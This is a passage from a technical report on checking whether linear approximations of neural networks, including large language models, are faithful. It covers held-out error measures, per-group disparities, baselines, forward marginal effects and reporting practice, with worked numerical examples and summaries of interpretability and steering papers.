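A tangent model matches the network exactly at its expansion point by construction, so agreement there is not evidence that the model is accurate elsewhere. The same is true of detached Jacobians. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that they match the outputs of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 to about a millionth of the output's standard deviation.

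The test therefore needs inputs that were not used to build the linear model. An analyst who tries several layers or multipliers and keeps the best needs one set of these inputs to make that choice and another for the final test.

For numerical outputs, a useful measure is the error as a share of the actual change:

relative error = ‖f(x) − f(μ) − J(μ)(x − μ)‖ / ‖f(x) − f(μ)‖

Patrawala and colleagues used this formula to check their Jacobians of single transformer layers. A perfect model scores 0, and a model that always predicts no change scores 1. The ratio can become huge when the output hardly changes, so the median is safer than the mean. For classifiers, the usual measure is faithfulness.

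An error averaged over all the inputs can hide where the linear model fails. To see how far from the mean it remains accurate, the analyst can divide each feature by its standard deviation, group the inputs into bins by distance from the mean, and compare the error across bins. With hundreds of features, nearly all inputs may be about equally far away, which makes the bins useless. The analyst can then run the network and the linear model at μ + t(x − μ), with t rising from 0.1 to 1. These inputs are artificial, but they show how the error changes with distance from the mean. If the error is about four times as large at t = 1 as at t = 0.5, the likely cause is smooth curvature. If it stays near zero and then jumps, the inputs have probably crossed a threshold.

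The errors also need to be measured separately for each group. Suppose a rare class makes up 5 percent of the data, and a linear model agrees with the network on 95 percent of inputs from the common classes but only 20 percent of inputs from the rare one. Overall agreement is still 91 percent. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes calculating agreement for each class when the classes differ greatly in size.

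*Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) summarises disparities by the largest difference between any group's score and the average, which is 71 percentage points in this invented example, and by the average difference between groups. The largest difference is more useful as a warning, because an average over many well-served groups can hide one bad result.

*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) found such differences when it tested LIME, a method that fits a separate simple model around each input, on four standard datasets used in fairness research. The largest gap between a group's accuracy and the average ranged from 0.1 to 21.4 percent. LIME's local models should be easier to get right than one linear model for all the data, so an analyst shouldn't assume that a linear model built at the mean is equally accurate for all groups.

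### Compare the linear model with a constant answer

High agreement means little if the network usually gives the same answer. As an illustration, suppose a network answers "no" for 65 percent of inputs and a linear model agrees with it on 70 percent. Always answering "no" would achieve 65 percent, which leaves 35 points to gain. The linear model gains five of them:

(70 − 65) / (100 − 65) = 14 percent of the possible gain

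In their January 2026 study of hallucination, Lu and colleagues made this comparison for linear maps of factual relations. They tested the maps on held-out facts that the language model got right. As a baseline, they always predicted the model's most frequent answer among the relation's training examples. The table shows averages over 28 relations, and the last column applies the calculation above to these averages.

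| Model | Linear map | Most frequent answer | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 52.7% | 19.8% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.4% | 19.9% | 46% |
| Mistral-7B | 54.2% | 19.8% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.8% | 19.9% | 44% |

The maps do more than repeat a default answer, but they achieve less than half of the possible gain. The averages also combine relations with very different baselines. The baseline is at least 50% for a relation with only two possible answers, because the more common one is right at least half the time, but it can be near zero for a relation with hundreds, so it is more informative to compare the maps with the baseline separately for each relation.

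Testing only facts that the model gets right also leaves out its mistakes. Gemma gave the correct first token for only 48 percent of facts, so its score of 52.7 percent doesn't show how well the maps reproduce its behaviour on the rest.

For numerical outputs, the share of variance explained includes this baseline already:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the network's outputs)

Always predicting the network's average output gives an R² of 0. A negative R² means that the linear model is worse than that constant.

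### Fit a line to the same data

If the linear model scores badly, the cause may be a poor expansion point or a network that no linear function can match. Fitting an affine function to the network's outputs by least squares helps to tell these apart. If this best affine fit explains little of the variation in the outputs, moving the expansion point cannot help, because every tangent model is also affine.

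The network with half its data at x = −1 and half at x = 1 shows the opposite case. Its outputs at these points are −0.9993 and 0.9993, so their variance is 0.9993² = 0.9987. All three lines in the table pass through the mean input and mean output, which are both zero. The table shows only the calculation at x = 1, because the squared errors at x = −1 are the same by symmetry.

| Slope used | Prediction | Network minus prediction | Squared error | R² |
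|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the mean, 0.283 | 0.283 | 0.717 | 0.514 | 1 − 0.514/0.9987 = 0.49 |
| Average, 2.003 | 2.003 | −1.003 | 1.007 | 1 − 1.007/0.9987 = −0.01 |
| Least-squares, 0.999 | 0.999 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The slope at the mean explains about half the variance, and the average slope predicts slightly worse than a constant. Since the fitted line explains all of the variance, the poor scores come from where the slopes were taken. For the product x₁x₂ in the previous section, even the fitted line explains none of the variance.

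If a tangent model scores below the fitted line, the analyst can diagnose the problem by first adjusting only its intercept, then also multiplying all its slopes by one constant. If adjusting the intercept removes most of the error, the slopes were adequate. If the multiplier removes most of it, the slopes had the right proportions but the wrong size, as with the maps for factual relations. If neither helps much, the relative sizes or signs of the coefficients are wrong, which matters most to someone who wants to rank features.

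With d inputs, the fitted linear model has d + 1 coefficients for each output, so it can usually match d + 1 or fewer examples exactly, even if the outputs are random. It therefore needs enough data to fit and held-out examples to test it. Lu and colleagues had fewer examples than coefficients for every relation. Adding a penalty on large coefficients reduced the error on new facts by 62 to 84 percent compared with the unpenalised solution that had the smallest coefficients, although both methods ranked the relations by faithfulness in nearly the same order. A poor score from an unpenalised fit may therefore reflect a shortage of data rather than a nonlinear network.

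*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) defines a network's linearity score as the R² of a linear model fitted to the network's outputs. On synthetic and real data, linear models that closely matched a network could still miss its improvement in prediction over simpler models. In several cases, they predicted the real outcomes less well than a linear model trained directly on the data.

Suppose 95 percent of the variance in a network's output comes from a linear trend and 5 percent from an interaction that only the network has learned. A linear model that captures the whole trend has an R² of 0.95 but misses the interaction. If the purpose is to explain why the network beats linear regression, the comparison should include a linear regression trained on the true outcomes.

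### Take steps as large as the variation in the data

A line can predict the outputs well and still mispredict how they change when an input changes. In the two-cluster network, the fitted line has a perfect R² but predicts only half the effect of a small step. So the next test is to change inputs and compare the actual change in output with the predicted one.

Scholbeck and colleagues call the real change a forward marginal effect. For a change h in one or more features, it is

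FME = f(x + h) − f(x)

with all other features held fixed. The calculation needs two runs of the network and no derivatives. The tangent model's prediction for the same step is J(μ)h, whatever the starting point x. Repeating the comparison from many held-out inputs shows whether one set of slopes is good enough for all of them.

The step should match how the coefficients will be used. Löwe, Scholbeck and colleagues (2023), who describe an R package for these calculations in *fmeffects*, suggest a natural unit, such as one kilogram of body weight, or else one standard deviation or a percentage of the interquartile range. For a categorical feature, the step is a switch to another category. In their example of daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., they switch each dry day to rain and leave the rainy days out of the average. Including the rainy days would add zeros and make rain appear to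 matter less.

A step can also be too small to reveal anything. The package's guide on CRAN, the main archive of R software, gives the example of models built from decision trees. Their output changes only in jumps, so a step has to be large enough to cross one. A step must also be large enough to cross any threshold in a neural network whose effect it is meant to show.

Steps can take an input outside the range of the training data, where the network's response may be arbitrary. If features depend on one another, even a one-standard-deviation step in a single feature can create an impossible input. Using the difference between two real inputs as the step is safer because it moves all the features together. Such steps also reveal some interactions that one-feature steps miss, though they don't show which feature caused the change.

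The forward marginal effect is exact for the whole step but doesn't describe what happens along the way. Scholbeck and colleagues therefore add a non-linearity measure. They draw a straight line, the secant, between the outputs at the two ends of the step, and compare it with the network at every point in between:

NLM = 1 − ∫₀¹ [f(x + th) − s(t)]² dt / ∫₀¹ [f(x + th) − f̄]² dt

Here t is the fraction of the step completed, s(t) is the secant's value and f̄ is the network's average output along the step. The formula is an R² for the path. A value of 1 means the output changes at a constant rate, so half the step has half the effect. At 0, the secant fits the output no better than the constant f̄, and below 0 it fits worse.

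A high NLM doesn't rule out a flat stretch in the middle of a step. In the two-cluster network, whose output is shaped like a staircase, the NLM is 0.56 for the step from −1 to 0, where the output rises half a stair and then stays level. It is 0.81 for the step from −1 to 1, although this longer step also includes the level part. The output varies more over the longer step, which makes the denominator larger, so the same kind of deviation lowers the NLM less. Scholbeck and colleagues used a threshold of 0.9 to mark steps as approximately linear, but acknowledged that the right threshold is debatable.

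The NLM doesn't test the tangent model directly, because the secant's slope comes from the two ends of the step and not from μ. When both ends lie in one linear region and the mean lies in another, the step can have an NLM of 1 even if J(μ) gets its effect completely wrong. An analyst therefore needs to compare the FME with J(μ)h to check the coefficients, and to use the NLM to find out whether any single slope describes the step. Löwe and colleagues also note that, when several features change, the NLM covers only the path on which they all change in proportion. Raising one feature first and then another could give different results along the way.

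A simple way to report the results is to regress the actual changes on the predicted ones, separately for each step size. *Dynamics Reveals Structure* (2026) does this for small updates to a language model's weights, and the method works equally well when linearising in the inputs instead. In that paper, the slope was near 1 and R² was high for step sizes up to 0.01, but the approximation broke down at 0.1. Both the slope and R² are necessary. If the slope is 2.5 and R² is high, the linear model ranks the changes correctly but makes them all 2.5 times too small. When R² is low, the predictions are unreliable for any particular change, even if a slope of 1 means they are about the right size on average.

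### Change an input as the linear model recommends

The most demanding test uses the linear model to choose how to change the input. Random steps mostly test typical directions, but someone acting on the coefficients will pick the direction in which the linear model predicts the largest improvement. If a few coefficients are too large by accident, the chosen change will rely heavily on them.

Under the linear model, the smallest input change that raises a single output by c is c·∇f(μ)/‖∇f(μ)‖². The small tanh network from earlier in the report has a gradient of (2.359, 0.786) at (0.5, 0), so raising its output by 1 should require adding 0.381 to x₁ and 0.127 to x₂. The actual rise is 0.78. The network's output rises by 98 percent of the target when the target is 0.1, but by only 60 percent when it is 2. A rise of 2 from this point is impossible because the network's output can never exceed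 3, a limit that the linear model does not represent.

*Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) gives a version of the earlier curvature bound for such changes inside a language model, measuring the size of the change with a chosen weighting. Besides the error from curvature, the change may miss its target because no combination of permitted changes reaches it even in the linear model. Recording the two errors separately is useful because a smaller change reduces only the error from curvature. The bound is hard to use as a guarantee because it requires knowing the greatest curvature over the whole range of permitted changes.

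Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, steer a language model using a linear model built at a mean. They collect prompts that show a wanted behaviour, such as harmless text, average the hidden states at the last token in each layer, and compute each layer's Jacobian at that average. The difference between this average and the one for unwanted prompts is the steering direction. They use the Jacobians to predict how adding to the hidden state in one layer will affect later layers, and choose what to add from these predictions with a standard method from control engineering.

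Jacobians taken at different hidden states in the same layer have been reported to be strongly correlated, which is one justification for using a single Jacobian per layer. This gives some support to linearising at a mean, but correlation ignores overall size, so a Jacobian and its double would correlate perfectly. Each transformer layer also adds its result to its input, which puts the same identity matrix into every Jacobian. This shared matrix may make the layer's own computation look more consistent across hidden states than it is, so anyone repeating the comparison should subtract it first.

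Skifstad and colleagues report that their method controls toxicity, truthfulness and refusal better than earlier steering methods. This is good evidence that the linear model is useful, but weaker evidence that it is accurate, because the controller corrects some of the linear model's errors. At every layer, the controller measures how far the real hidden state is from its target and scales the next addition accordingly. To test the linear model itself, an analyst would fix all the additions in advance and compare the predicted final state with the real one.

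As a control, the analyst can make a random change of the same length as the recommended one. If the random change moves the output almost as much, the coefficients have contributed little. The analyst should also check the outputs that were supposed to stay the same, because a change can produce the intended answer even when the linear model is inaccurate, as happened with the edits in relation decoding.

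### Remedies and their costs

If the fitted line scores well within each cluster or class but the tangent model at the overall mean does not, the simplest remedy is to expand at each group's own mean. In the two-cluster network, the tangent model at x = 1 predicts 1.200 at x = 1.1, where the network gives 1.197. But it predicts −1.00 at x = 0, where the network gives 0, so it does not describe how the output changes from one cluster to the other.

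The analyst also has to decide which linear model applies to a new input. Using the network's predicted class is easy, but the linear model then explains only how the score varies within that class, not why the network predicted it. If there are no obvious groups, Löwe and colleagues use a decision tree to find inputs with similar forward marginal effects. They warn that these groups can change considerably when the data change a little, so the search is worth repeating on different samples.

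The analyst can build tangent models at many real inputs and keep a few that together cover the data. *ExplainReduce* (2025) does this for local explanations in general, reducing a large set to a small representative one. It also measures instability, the average error when each local model predicts the network's output for the nearest neighbours of its own input. For one output, each extra point requires only a forward and a backward pass. The main drawback is that the reader has several lists of coefficients to compare. The predictions can also jump where one linear model takes over from another.

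Adding second-order terms from the Hessian can account for smooth curvature and interactions between pairs of features. This adds d(d + 1)/2 coefficients per output, which is 465 for 30 measurements and 307,720 for a 784-pixel image, too many to read as a list. Second-order terms also can't reveal a threshold away from μ, and they can make predictions worse for large changes.

A fitted line is the best choice for predicting the network's outputs with the least average error. It needs more data than a tangent model, and its coefficients may misrepresent the effect of changing one feature, especially when features are correlated.

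If the linear model fits poorly even within sensible groups, a list of coefficients is the wrong kind of summary. The analyst can instead report forward marginal effects for a few important changes, plot the output along a path, or describe the interaction directly. These results are exact for the changes tested, but each new question requires running the network again, and they provide no short formula for untested cases.

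### What to report

A table of coefficients gives readers no way to judge where the linear model applies. A report should also state:

- **The expansion point:** which inputs went into the mean, how they were preprocessed, and whether the expansion was in the raw input or a hidden state. For a language model, this includes the layer, the token position and the surrounding text.
- **The output:** a logit, a difference between logits, a probability or another quantity, and any multiplier applied to the slopes.
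- **The range tested:** how far the held-out inputs lay from the mean, and which features moved, separately or together, and by how much.
- **The error by distance:** the result in each distance bin and for each step size, alongside the scores of a constant answer and a fitted line.
- **The subsets where it fails:** the size of each group and its error, including groups too small to affect the average.

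The two-cluster network is linearised at x = 0, the mean of its data, halfway between the clusters at −1 and 1. The output is the network's raw value. On data at the two clusters, the tangent model explains 49 percent of the variance in the output, compared with 0 for a constant and 100 percent for a fitted line. It underestimates the change in output from the mean to either cluster by a factor of 3.5, and the effect of a small step inside either cluster by a factor of seven.
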